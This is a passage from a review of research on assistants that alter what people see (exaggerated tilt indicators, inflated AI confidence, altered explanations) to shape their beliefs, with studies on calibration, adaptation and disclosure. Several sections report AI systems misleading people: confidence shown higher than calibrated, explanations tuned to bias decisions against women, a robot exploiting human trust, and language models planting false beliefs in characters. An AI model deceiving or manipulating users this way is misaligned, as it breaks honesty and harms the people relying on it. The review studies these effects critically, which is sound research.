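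The other possible explanation is that players misjudged the physics. In their 2018 study of the game, Reddy and colleagues observed that people played as though they underestimated gravity. Someone who sees the current tilt correctly but expects the craft to move too slowly will fire the thrusters too late. An indicator that exaggerates the tilt could prompt them to fire earlier by also making them overestimate the current tilt.

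Some of the missing evidence for the navigation game may already exist. Reddy and colleagues show the screen that players used, which includes the question "What are your possible current positions and orientations?" In the example, the player typed seven numbers, one for each possibility. If the true one was among them and the player thought all seven equally likely, the player gave it a probability of one in seven, or a log-likelihood of −1.95. The researchers could have scored real players in much the same way as simulated ones, but they report no analysis of these answers.

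Answering the question before every move may have helped players keep track of where they were, so the scores wouldn't show how people navigate when they aren't asked it. The scores would still show whether players' lists were more accurate with ASE than with the plain guide.

### Asking players what they believe

Researchers who study awareness in aviation and similar work often pause a simulation and ask people about its current state. *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (Kolb and Feigh, 2024) used this method in a cooking game that people played alongside a robot. Players could see only part of the kitchen. Every 30 seconds the game stopped for two multiple-choice questions, such as where the nearest tomato was or how many more soups the team could make.

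Kolb and Feigh then tried to predict the answers of 30 players from what had been in their view. They assumed in their model that players took in and remembered everything they had seen, and the model scored only 55% to 75% on average. Asking people is therefore better than inferring their answers from even a complete record of what they have been shown.

The same method would also work for Lunar Lander. The game could stop at unpredictable moments and blank the screen, and the player could tilt a hand-held board to show how far they think the craft is leaning. The experimenter shouldn't reveal how accurate the answers were, or players could learn to correct for the exaggeration.

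Each player would use the true indicator, one with their own learned exaggeration, and one with the group's average exaggeration, in an order that varied between players. The experimenter would fit the user models in an earlier session, so that ASE didn't have to come last. Comparing the two exaggerated indicators would show whether it's worth fitting the display to the individual.

Suppose a player's answers at a tilt of 10° vary by about 6° from one pause to the next (an invented figure). Averaging forty answers reduces the uncertainty to about 1°, small enough to detect that a player believes the tilt is 7°. With two pauses per run, forty answers take twenty runs with each indicator, twice as many as Reddy and colleagues used.

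If ASE works as intended, players' answers should be too small with the true indicator and about right with each player's own exaggerated indicator. If players see the tilt correctly but steer gently or misjudge the physics, their answers should be about right with the true indicator and too large with the exaggerated one, even as their landings improve.

A fourth indicator that exaggerates the tilt by more than the amount calculated from the user model would help test the magnifying-glass explanation. Players should do worse with it than with ASE's indicator if accurate beliefs are what improve the landings, but they might do as well or better if they mainly need to notice small tilts.

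The pauses could change how people play, since someone who expects questions about tilt will pay more attention to it. Some runs should therefore have no pauses, to check whether ASE still helps. The evidence would be more convincing if the players whose answers improved most also improved most at landing, though with only twelve players that pattern would be hard to distinguish from chance.

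## Later experiments with people

Most later tests display a machine's confidence in its advice as a number, which is simpler than a tilt indicator. If the machine's calibrated confidence is 80% and people give that figure too little weight, the machine could show 90% instead, just as ASE turns the indicator further than the craft has tilted.

### Showing more confidence than the machine has

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people 32 questions with two possible answers each. People answered by moving a pointer along a scale, and the further they moved it from the middle, the more money they stood to win or lose. They then saw the AI's advice as a second mark on the scale and could move their pointer again. Some people judged which period a painting came from, while others identified American cities from photographs,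 looked for sarcasm in online comments, or guessed incomes from census records. The AI's advice was really the average answer of an earlier group of people, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

The researchers first collected almost 7,900 responses from 246 people. About half the time, people left their answer where it was after seeing the advice. The user model therefore has two steps. One small neural network predicts whether a person will move the pointer, and another predicts how far. The researchers then looked for the best way to change the displayed confidence, using the formula

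$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha |A| + \beta)}}$$

Here $A$ is the AI's real confidence, expressed as log odds, and $g(A)$ is the probability displayed. With $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0, the display shows the AI's real confidence. With $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 1, a confidence of 60% is displayed as 80%, 90% is displayed as 96%, and the displayed confidence is never below 73%. The recommended answer stays the same.

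They chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimise the average negative log probability that the person would end up assigning to the right answer. ASE uses the same score when the assistant is certain of the state. Unlike ASE in Lunar Lander, this method uses one curve for everyone. The fitted $\beta$ was large, so even uncertain advice looked fairly certain.

New American participants, 50 for each kind of question, then saw either the real confidence or the exaggerated one. Exaggeration raised final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. The researchers next tried the same curve on 100 people in the United Kingdom.

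| UK task | Accuracy of the advice | Gain in people's final accuracy | Rise in how often people moved the pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 90% | 8.5 points | 10.1 points |
| Cities | 87% | 1.7 points | 16.9 points |
| Both | 89% | 5.2 points | 14.3 points |

On the city photographs, exaggeration made people move the pointer much more often but barely improved their answers. The British test also left out sarcasm and incomes, where the advice was right only 78% of the time. With the American and British data combined, a gain in accuracy this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

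Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that "the AI can mislead the user" in their experiments. They say they wanted to show why designers should take human behaviour into account, and are not proposing the method for practical use.

### When exaggeration does harm

Two years later, another experiment had the opposite result. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people which of three cities a photograph came from. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

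| Average displayed confidence | How often people adopted the advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

The overconfident AI led people to accept more wrong advice, and the underconfident one led them to reject more good advice. Only about a quarter of the people with the overconfident AI noticed anything wrong.

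The quality of the advice explains part of the difference between the two experiments. Exaggeration mostly matters when the person and the machine disagree, and it helps if the machine is usually right then. In the data that Vodrahalli and colleagues used to build their user model, people working alone got 64% of the art questions right, and the advice was right 90% of the time. If the errors people made were unrelated to the errors in the advice, the advice would be right in 84% of disagreements. The same calculation gives 74% for cities, 60% for incomes and 57% for sarcasm. Following the advice more often therefore helps a lot with art and hardly at all with sarcasm, which fits the larger gains that Vodrahalli and colleagues saw on art and cities.

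Their simulations show the same trend. Exaggeration raised accuracy by 3.1 points when the advice was right 85% of the time, but by only 0.7 points at 75%. Extending that line to 70%, the level in the experiment by Li and colleagues, gives a loss of about half a point. The actual loss, compared with the calibrated AI, was 4.7 points, so something else must have contributed. One possible reason is that Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their curve to how people use advice, while Li and colleagues only made the confidence higher or lower.

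People sometimes give advice too little weight and sometimes too much. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they were only 49.8% accurate after seeing its answer. They could have done much better by copying it. The surer they were beforehand, the less often they switched. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people followed a language model's advice 83% of the time from the first trial of one experiment. Even after feedback that the model had argued for a false answer four times in a row, it persuaded people with little confidence in their own answer 61% of the time. Exaggerating the AI's confidence might help people who underuse its advice, but it would be dangerous for people who follow it too readily.

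### Do people misread the number or overrate themselves?

An assistant that exaggerates its confidence may be compensating for people who read "80%" as less than 80%, or for people who read it correctly but trust their own opinion too much.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, came close to isolating the first error. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots and an AI's judgment of which colour had the most, with its confidence. The colours were in fact equally common, so people had nothing of their own to go on. They had to say whether the AI was right. From 50 such answers per person, the researchers estimated how people converted the displayed confidence $c$ into a belief $v$ that the AI was right:

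$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

At the start, $b$ averaged 0.60 and $w$ averaged 0.69. Someone with these values would take a displayed 50% to mean about 65%. Inverting the formula, as ASE does with its user model, gives the number to display. The machine should show 59% to make this person believe 70%, and 97% to make them believe 95%. The two errors cancel at about 87%, and below that this person already believes the machine too much. So the exaggeration of hesitant advice in the 2022 experiment probably worked by overcoming people's attachment to their first answers, not by correcting how they read the number.

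Vodrahalli and colleagues also never told people which answers were right. Li and Steyvers gave that feedback after every trial, and people who had an overconfident AI judged it correctly 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. An exaggeration that works at first could therefore lose its effect within minutes if the person can check the results.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, assumed that people do misread probabilities, and corrected for it with a published user model. In prospect theory, an account of how people weigh risks, a probability $p$ feels like

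$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma$ = 0.71, the value an international survey found for Americans, 90% feels like 79%. A forecaster would have to show 91% to make an 80% chance feel like 80%. The researchers used an approximate formula, which gives 94%.

Nizri and colleagues had 150 people say how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a rain forecast, and 175 people act as bank officers deciding on loans. In both tasks, people's decisions correlated more strongly with the forecast when they saw corrected numbers than when they saw calibrated ones. But the correction also spreads the forecasts further apart, which tends to raise a correlation by itself. People's trust ratings for the system did not differ clearly between the two kinds of forecast. The loan officers earned bonuses for good decisions, but Nizri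 and colleagues don't compare how good the decisions were with each kind.

### Adjusting the number without exaggerating

A machine can also take a person's opinion into account and still show a true number. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested this in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* with 703 people playing a card game. The player sees 21 cards from a pile of 65, guesses whether a card drawn at random from the pile is red or black, and states how sure they are. An AI then shows its own probability, and the player can revise the guess.

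The AI was perfectly calibrated, but the experimenters controlled which cards people saw. In one group, the sample contained too few red cards whenever the pile had more than expected from the AI's number, and too many whenever it had fewer. The players' own impressions therefore misled them in the cases where those impressions could have added useful information. The rate at which these players recovered from a wrong first guess was at least 15 percentage points lower than in the other groups.

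For another group with the same misleading samples, the researchers adjusted the AI's number to the player's stated confidence. They used data from 302 earlier players to make the number accurate separately for people who felt sure and people who felt unsure. This gave players better information than before without exaggeration, but it raised the rate at which they made the best guess by only about 2 points, and the evidence was strong only for players whose first guess had been right. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) extends the idea using data from two studies of real people. It shows that an algorithm can learn more quickly which decision to make from the person's confidence and the machine's when the two fit each other.

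### Altered explanations

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, changed an AI's explanations but not its advice. The AI might predict, for example, that somebody earns more than $50,000, and list how much the person's age, education and working hours contributed to the prediction. The researchers trained a network on the decisions of 272 people to predict how someone would respond to a given explanation. They then used the network to find the explanation most likely to produce the decision they wanted. The altered contributions still had to add up in favor of the AI's actual recommendation.

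People did better on most of the four tasks when the researchers aimed for good decisions. When the researchers aimed for biased ones, such as judging men's incomes to be high and women's low, people's decisions became significantly less fair. Participants generally noticed nothing odd about the explanations in either case. The researchers used the same network to predict people's responses for both purposes and changed only the target.

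A machine can also cause harm unintentionally if it errs in the same direction as the person. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people decide whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. People tend to neglect how rare a disease is. One version of the AI had learned from data with too many dengue cases, and the researchers found that its bias and the participants' neglect of rarity reinforced each other. ASE would have the same problem if its assistant had learned from skewed data.

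### Telling a driver what the fog hides

The later work most similar to ASE is *MIRROR* (Chen, Fong and Soh, 2022), which tested a driving assistant with 21 people in a simulator of a foggy motorway. The car's laser sensors could detect vehicles that the driver couldn't see. The assistant could draw a box around a car ahead or announce one approaching from behind, so it chose which true facts to give the driver and didn't alter any readings.

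To decide what to mention, MIRROR first estimates what the driver can already see. It starts with a program that has learned to drive by itself and adds a filter that removes everything beyond a certain distance in each direction. Six drives were enough to fit the filter to a driver. The fitted filters showed that people could see cars beside them but not far ahead or behind, roughly as expected in fog. MIRROR then simulates what the driver would do after each possible message and picks messages based on how much safer they make the driving, minus a penalty for each message.

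Drivers had significantly fewer collisions with MIRROR than with an assistant whose user model imitated drivers' past actions. They also had fewer collisions with MIRROR than with no assistant. The order of the assistants varied from driver to driver, but everyone drove without help first, so practice may explain some of the difference between MIRROR and no assistant.

In earlier tests on simulated people, the imitation model predicted their actions more accurately than MIRROR did, yet it led to worse advice. A user model can evidently predict a person's actions well and still be wrong about what the person can see. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own method may not be able to separate differences in perception from differences in driving style, the problem that arose with the gentle pilot.

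They also tested a version of MIRROR that used the ASE rule and chose messages to bring the driver's belief as close as possible to the assistant's. It communicated more than five times as much as the ordinary MIRROR, but people did not drive significantly better with it. It repeatedly told drivers that there was no car behind them, and drivers called it "too talkative" and "distracting and annoying". Of the 21 drivers, 7 were more comfortable with it than with the ordinary MIRROR, but only 3 would have chosen it for a drive of more than an hour.

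This is evidence against using ASE unchanged for spoken messages, but it doesn't settle whether accurate beliefs are the wrong goal, because the belief-matching version also lacked the ordinary version's forward planning and its penalty for each message. With such a penalty, it might not have mentioned the empty road behind.

### Correcting for delay and distance

Khalil and Kwon recount that early predictive displays for remote control calculated the present view from the machine's known motion and the geometry of its camera. For road vehicles, designers have usually drawn graphics over the video. Newer systems generate whole frames, and *Real-time Video Prediction With Fast Video Interpolation Model and Prediction Training* (2025) describes how this can reduce the delay a user perceives to almost zero.

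Even with a corrected picture, the driver may misjudge where the car is. Network delay also fluctuates, so the software has to estimate how far ahead to predict. At 50 km/h, a display that corrects for 200 milliseconds when the true delay is 300 shows the car 1.4 metres behind its real position.

Predicted pictures raised scores in the 2020 driving game. In Musicant and colleagues' simulated city, however, the extra delay hardly affected driving, so predicted pictures would have had little to improve. A designer would first need to find out whether a given delay does any harm.

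Recent studies describe errors in judging distance more than ways to correct them. *The Impact of Navigation on Proxemics in an Immersive Virtual Environment* (2025) reviews earlier findings that these errors generally grow with distance in virtual reality. It cites one comparison with real life in which people underestimated distances in depth but not from side to side. A correction would therefore have to stretch the scene only in depth. If people perceive 82% of the true depth, a table 4 metres away would have to be shown 4.9 metres away. A table one metre deep would also become 1.2 metres deep while keeping its width, so the correction could make people misjudge its shape.

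People also misjudge where sounds come from. In *Auditory and Visual Virtualization in 6DoF XR* (2026), people judged which of several loudspeakers a sound came from. When headphones simulated the sound, they picked speakers that were too near, and the error grew with distance. When the sound was real and only the visual scene was virtual, they made more mistakes but in no particular direction. Moving the simulated sounds further away might correct the first error, which is a bias, but would not reduce the second, which is noise. The study did not try a correction.

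Some displays need correcting even for a viewer who judges distance perfectly. A see-through headset can draw a label in the wrong place because its camera and the wearer's eye are in different positions. *See What I Mean?* (2025) compares ways of redrawing the image from the eye's position and at the depth where the wearer is looking. Redrawing makes the image more faithful, whereas optimising a display for someone who underestimates depth would make it less faithful.

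### Machines that keep track of beliefs

A robot must work out what a person believes before it can correct those beliefs. *Latent Emission-Augmented Perspective-Taking (LEAPT) for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Lim and colleagues, 2023) presents a robot model that infers what a person can see and what they believe as a result, but does not try to change those beliefs. In one simulated test, a person sees which of two boxes holds a drill and walks away. If the robot then swaps the boxes, it must infer that the person still believes the drill is where it was. In tests with real people in virtual reality, the model predicted their beliefs better than competing methods did.

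Language models can also change beliefs through actions alone, at least in a simple world. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave six models control over characters and objects in a set of rooms, and a list of beliefs to produce in the characters. To make a character wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, for example, a model can put the clock there while she watches, send her out, and then remove it. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to beat a group of 40 people who did the same tasks. The newest of these models is from 2025, so current models may well do better.

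The beliefs were those of scripted characters, who accept whatever they last witnessed, whereas a real person might wonder why somebody had sent her out of the room. The 40 people only provided a score for comparison, and nobody tried to change their beliefs.

Both the models and the people found true beliefs easier to produce than false ones. For one model, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of the odds with a true one. Deception is harder because the model has to hide something. Slater and colleagues consider this a good sign for safety, but the result doesn't show which beliefs a model would choose to produce, because the researchers had told the models which ones to produce.

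Correcting a false belief at the right moment seems harder still. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested robots in simulated homes with simulated people. In one example, David looks for an apple in the wrong place, and the robot should fetch it for him from the refrigerator, but only once the mistake gets in his way. The researchers' system, MindClaw, keeps one list of where things are and another of where each person thinks they are.

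MindClaw stepped in on time in about 36% of the cases that called for it and completed 14% of the tasks. GPT-5.4, working without MindClaw's lists, stepped in on time in 11% of those cases and completed 4% of the tasks. When the researchers took the lists away from MindClaw, it completed no tasks. Almost all the systems stayed silent when they should have, but one did so by never stepping in. The belief-matching version of MIRROR sent messages that weren't needed, so a useful test has to count both unneeded messages and missed ones.

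The robot's estimate of the world can also be wrong. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm on a wheelchair that can explain why it won't do something and accept a correction. If it won't put a mug in the microwave because its records show the door as closed, the user can reply that the door is open, and the software changes the record. In tests on a simulated copy of the robot, the software explained missing objects correctly every time and unmet conditions 79% of the time. Some of the failures came from odd names in the records, such as a kitchen cabinet listed under its IKEA product name, which the language model mistook for a bag. The researchers operated the robot themselves and did not test it with other users.

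ASE has no such step, because it treats every disagreement as the person's mistake. But a robot that accepts every correction will copy the person's errors into its records.

### Which studies measured beliefs

| Study | People | Evidence about beliefs | Evidence about performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | Real | Confidence in each answer | Correct answers |
| Li and colleagues | Real | Whether people noticed the miscalibration | Correct answers |
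| Li and Steyvers | Real | Judgments of whether the AI was right | The same judgments |
| Nizri and colleagues | Real | None | How closely decisions followed forecasts |
| Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez | Real | Confidence before and after advice | Best guesses |
| Li and Yin | Real | None | Quality and fairness of decisions |
| Chen and colleagues on MIRROR | Real | None | Collisions |
| Slater and colleagues | Scripted characters | Beliefs stored in the program | Goals achieved |
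| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated | The robot's own record of beliefs | Tasks completed |

The 2022 confidence experiment is the closest to the missing test of ASE, because it altered a display for real people and recorded how sure they were afterwards. Besides accuracy, Vodrahalli and colleagues report a score that counts a person's confidence as positive when the person is right and negative when wrong. In the British test, exaggeration raised this score by 0.149.

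The score also rewards overconfidence. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time and marks their confidence on a scale from 0 (undecided) to 1 (certain). If their confidence in each answer is also 80%, they place the pointer at 0.6 and score 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36 on average. If the display raises their confidence to 95% on every question, they place it at 0.9 and score 0.54, although they are right no more often. The log-likelihood that Reddy and colleagues used for simulated people would fall from −0.50 to −0.64, because the person's beliefs have become less accurate. The rise in correct answers is good evidence that people made better choices, but the rise in confidence could mean that their beliefs became either more or less accurate. Scoring the recorded pointer positions by log-likelihood would show which happened.

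## What happens when people adapt or are told

Reddy and colleagues assume that people keep reading the display and steering in the same way after the assistant starts altering what they see. They add that when people do adapt, performance tends to improve, but they give no measurements of this. Lunar Lander players did not return to the true indicator after their ten runs with the exaggerated one. Those runs took each player less than two minutes, which is too little time to show what months of use would do.

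### A correction that outlasts the bias

A pilot perceives only 70% of a displayed tilt, so when the craft leans by 10°, the assistant shows 14.3° and the pilot believes the tilt is 10°. If the pilot then learns to read angles correctly, perhaps by flying another craft with an ordinary indicator, the exaggerated display makes them believe the tilt is 14.3°, which is 43% too high. A plain display becomes more accurate than the exaggerated one once the pilot has lost about two-fifths of the original bias.

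People learn from errors they can notice, and a well-fitted display leaves few to notice. If the pilot believes the craft leans by 10° and it behaves that way, nothing prompts them to change. The gentle pilot, who perceived tilt correctly all along, sees 14.3° and may discover that the craft leans less than that. Having learned to allow for the exaggeration, they would read a true 10° as 7° when the assistant is off, so the assistant would have created the bias it had wrongly attributed to them.

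| Pilot | Belief with the exaggerated indicator | Belief after a return to the true indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Still perceives 70% of the angle shown | 10° | 7° |
| Perceived 70%, then learned to read angles correctly | 14.3° | 10° |
| Read angles correctly, then learned to allow for the exaggeration | 10° | 7° |

ASE can follow such changes because it refits the user model after every run, but it adapts slowly because each fit includes all the old runs. If a pilot perceives 70% of the tilt for 15 runs and all of it for the next five, the model's estimate will be roughly 78%, and the pilot will overestimate tilts by 29%. After ten more runs, the overestimate will still be 18%. Giving recent runs more weight would shorten the lag, but the estimate would be noisier because it would rest on fewer runs.

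### Two learners correcting the same error

Faster refitting has its own problem, because the pilot and the machine may both correct the same error. Let $e$ be the logarithm of the believed tilt divided by the real tilt, so that it is zero when the pilot is right. If the pilot removes a fraction $a$ of the error in each round and the machine removes a fraction $b$, then

$$e_{n+1} = (1 - a - b)\,e_n$$

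Suppose the pilot and the machine each remove the whole error at the same time. The craft leans by 10°, but the pilot believes it leans by 7°. The pilot learns to read angles correctly just as the machine starts to show 14.3°, so the pilot now believes 14.3°. Both then undo their corrections, the pilot believes 7° again, and the cycle never ends. If each removes only 80% of the error, the pilot's belief goes from 7° to 12.4°, 8.8° and 10.8°, and gradually settles at 10°. The belief doesn't overshoot if the fractions they remove add up to one or less.

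The fractions also determine how much the pilot learns. If both sides correct at the same slow rate, the pilot ends up perceiving 84% of the tilt and the machine supplies the rest, but the pilot's share falls to 75% if the machine corrects four times as fast as the pilot. A machine that corrects quickly therefore leaves people with more of their original bias when it is switched off.

A gentle pilot can cause the machine to adjust the indicator in the wrong direction. Suppose this pilot wants to correct 7° of a 10° lean and learns to steer more softly when the indicator exaggerates. The machine, which assumes firm steering, measures a 7° correction in response to a displayed 14.3° and estimates that the pilot perceives only 49% of the tilt. It then shows 20.4°, then 29.2°, and the angle keeps growing. Limiting the exaggeration would stop this, as would asking the pilot what angle they see.

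### How fast people adapt to a distorted view

Experiments with prism goggles give some idea of how fast people adapt. In *Limited Plasticity of Prismatic Visuomotor Adaptation* (Spang, Wischhusen and Fahle, 2017), people threw soft balls at a spot two metres away while prisms shifted their view about 16° to one side. The first throw missed by 13° or 14° on average. The error shrank quickly at first and then slowly, to about 1° after 120 throws and 0.6° after 240. When people took the goggles off, their first throw missed by 10° or 11° in the other direction. Most of this aftereffect was gone within 90 throws.

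In a second task, people pointed at a target with a hand they could see only at the end of the movement. The aftereffect was 49% of the shift, compared with 63–69% for throwing. Spang and colleagues also cite evidence that adaptation does not transfer between throwing and pointing. A user model that an assistant fits in one task may therefore be wrong for the same person in another.

Petitet, O'Reilly and O'Shea (2018), in *Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation*, describe the traditional two-process explanation, which they would like to replace with a more mathematical one. People quickly learn to compensate by deliberately aiming to one side. More slowly, their senses of where the eyes and the hand are pointing realign, and this slow process causes most of the aftereffect. If the same holds for displays, a pilot who deliberately allows for an exaggerated indicator could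 stop when told that the exaggeration had been turned off, but a pilot whose perception had changed could not.

Prisms are easy to adapt to because the shift is constant and the thrower sees every miss. Drivers who use curved mirrors get less feedback. A convex mirror shows more of the road but makes cars look smaller, and so further away. Flannagan, Sivak and Traube (1996), in *Driver Perceptual Adaptation to Nonplanar Rearview Mirrors*, asked people to judge the distance of a car in a flat mirror and two kinds of curved mirror. People did this first without feedback, then with it, then without it again. Their overestimation with the convex mirror shrank quickly once feedback began, but after about an hour they still overestimated distances in both curved mirrors compared with the flat one.

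de Vos (2001) found that drivers accepted smaller gaps in traffic when they used curved mirrors, and that experience generally did not make up for this, except among drivers used to evenly curved convex mirrors. But Hecht and Brauer (2007), in *Convex rear view mirrors compromise distance and time-to-contact judgements*, did not find the usual overestimation in a real setting. Estimates were right on average but varied more from one to the next. A display that corrected for overestimation would have biased those people's estimates without reducing the variation.

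In the same line of work, the study most like an optimised display is *Camera–Monitor Systems as An Opportunity to Compensate for Perceptual Errors* (Wögerbauer, Hecht and Wessels, 2023). Some new cars have a camera and screen in place of the side mirror, so software can change how large an approaching car looks. The study used this to cancel one bias with another. People ignore acceleration, so they think an accelerating car will arrive later than it will, but they also think large objects will arrive sooner than small ones. In the first experiment, 18 students judged the arrival of accelerating cars 1.70 seconds too late on average. When the car on the screen gradually grew to three times its size, the average error fell to 0.03 seconds.

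Nobody had explained the swelling to the students, though some remarked that the car sometimes seemed to change size while barely moving. They never saw when the car would really have arrived, so they had little feedback to learn from. Wögerbauer and colleagues warn that people who repeatedly make such judgments adjust them to whatever feedback they get, and a driver on a real road would see the car arrive.

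### Robots whose influence fades

In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had people share a simulated road with an autonomous car that tried to slow them down, for instance by moving into their lane. The car's design assumed a person would always respond to the same move in the same way. In 36 encounters, 45 people chose online whether to yield or pass, and ten others drove with a wheel and pedals. Both groups yielded less as they got to know the car, except at the online roundabout, where people had rarely yielded in the first place. The ten drivers had practised alone until they reached expert scores, so improved driving skill is unlikely to explain why they yielded less.

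Sagheb and colleagues then built robots that plan for people adapting to them. One was a drone that crossed the path of 11 people carrying blocks across a room. It was rewarded for keeping them unsure of its aims, which led it to switch at random between yielding early and yielding late. Over 25 crossings, it had to back away for less time than a predictable drone did. In a driving study with 20 people, a car that planned for adaptation kept influencing them through 30 encounters in each of two settings. Adding random jitter to the older car's movements did not make its influence last. People rated the car that planned for adaptation the hardest to predict.

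This remedy doesn't suit a display. If the indicator's exaggeration varied between 1.2 and 1.7 times so that nobody could learn it, a pilot who perceives 70% of the tilt would perceive a 10° lean as anything from 8.4° to 11.9°. The effect may also fade more slowly with a display. The drivers resisted because the car was making them lose points, whereas a lander pilot whose landings improve has no motive to work around the indicator.

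Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, study robots that rely on a person taking their behaviour at face value. In their main example, a robot and a person are setting a table, and each would rather the other did the carrying. The robot could bring two plates but brings one. A trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and fetches the rest. In one version, trusting the robot instead of seeing through the trick lowers the person's score from 4 to 2 and raises the robot's from 2.4 to 2.8.

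The strategy can backfire if the person doesn't learn as expected. In simulations of pushing a table towards a goal, the robot first pulled the table the wrong way to show that it disliked the work. Both ended up better off when the simulated person drew the intended conclusion, but when the person drew none, the robot had wasted its effort and could do worse than simpler robots. Losey and Sadigh suggest that a robot unsure how the person learns should send fewer such signals. Similarly, a display can exaggerate less. If it shows 12° for a 10° lean, a pilot who perceives 70% of the tilt underestimates the lean by 1.6°, compared with 3° under no exaggeration. A pilot who perceives all of the tilt overestimates the lean by 2°, compared with 4.3° if the display exaggerated enough to fully correct the first pilot's estimate.

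### Telling people about the alteration

The largest body of evidence on disclosure concerns nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any option, most often by preselecting one. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* pooled 117 effects from 23 publications and found that nudges changed behaviour more when people knew about them. An earlier draft, which Paunov co-wrote, pooled 19 studies and found no difference. Either result would be encouraging, but 88% of the effects in the later analysis came from preselected options, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. In *Transparency and nudging*, Michaelsen (2024) also disputes on methodological grounds the common conclusion that disclosing a nudge leaves its effect unchanged.

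Even if that conclusion is right, it may not apply to an altered display. A preselected option still saves effort when a person knows why it was preselected, but an exaggerated indicator stops helping if the pilot corrects for it, and a wrong correction can do harm. For example, a pilot who perceives 70% of the displayed tilt would see an indicator at 14.3° as 10°, the true tilt. If told only that the indicator exaggerates, the pilot might guess that it doubles every reading and conclude that the tilt is 5°, which is less accurate than the 7° they would perceive on the plain display. It might be better to tell the pilot that most people perceive too little tilt, that the indicator makes up for this, and that they should trust what they see.

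People may not be able to correct for the exaggeration anyway, even if they know about it. The throwers knew they were wearing goggles and saw the room shift when they put them on, yet their first throws missed by 80% or more of the shift. They improved by seeing where the ball landed. Hecht and Brauer note that even people who know the laws of reflection often accept badly wrong reflections as correct.

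Telling people about the alteration is probably more damaging when the display is a number. Someone who learns that an AI shows 96% when its real confidence is 90% can read 96% as 90%. An experimenter could test this by telling half the users of each kind of display about the alteration and asking all of them what they believe. Neither Reddy and colleagues nor Wögerbauer and colleagues ran that test.

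A person who discovers the alteration without an explanation may also stop trusting instruments that are accurate. If our pilot starts dividing every tilt reading by 1.43, the pilot will believe the tilt is 4.9° when a plain indicator shows 10°. People may misjudge the machine's goal, too. Losey and Sadigh had ten people balance a simulated pole on a cart with a robot that sometimes tipped the pole on purpose, to get them more involved. Their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pole upright averaged 3.45 out of 7, compared with 5.60 for a robot that always helped, even though keeping the pole upright was its goal. People felt they understood the two robots about equally well, so they didn't realize they had misjudged one.

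### Dependence and failure

A person who relies on a tool can lose the ability to do without it. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) extend this familiar worry from skills to beliefs. They describe three stages, in which a person adopts a belief because of what an AI told them, acts on it, and keeps it in other settings. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, goes to the expensive shop it suggests, and is eventually seen as the sort of person who shops there.

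A tilt indicator gets through the first two stages many times a minute but hardly reaches the third, because a belief about the current tilt is soon out of date. The pilot's habit of reading tilt could last, though. A spoken guide is closer to their worry, since a traveller who hears only the landmarks the software picks may build a mental map of the building almost entirely from those.

Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, discuss chatbots that adapt to a user while the user adapts to them. They expect people, without noticing, to ask narrower questions, check less, and grow more confident but no more accurate. Neither paper reports an experiment, so both explain how dependence might arise but don't show how common or severe it is.

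An optimised display is most likely to make people dependent by hiding the errors they would otherwise learn from. A pilot who has used the exaggerated indicator for a year may still perceive only 70% of a tilt. If the assistant fails and the indicator goes back to the true reading, the pilot is no worse at reading tilt than on the first day, but may now be flying in conditions a beginner would avoid. With a warning light, the pilot would know that the correction had gone, but the prism results suggest that knowing this would only partly help.

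The switch can also cause errors for someone who has adapted to the conditions rather than to the assistant. The students who practised with a delayed cursor tended to stop short once the delay was gone. A remote driver who has learned to steer ahead of late video could make the same kind of error when someone installs a predictive display, and the opposite error if the display breaks down after the driver has got used to it.

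One precaution is to turn the assistant off now and then at a safe moment. The person would get some practice, and the machine would get fresh data on how they read a plain display. But this can hurt performance. Losey and Sadigh's pole-tipping robot, a rougher version of the same idea, got people to do more of the balancing, but the pole stayed upright less of the time.

### Training people instead

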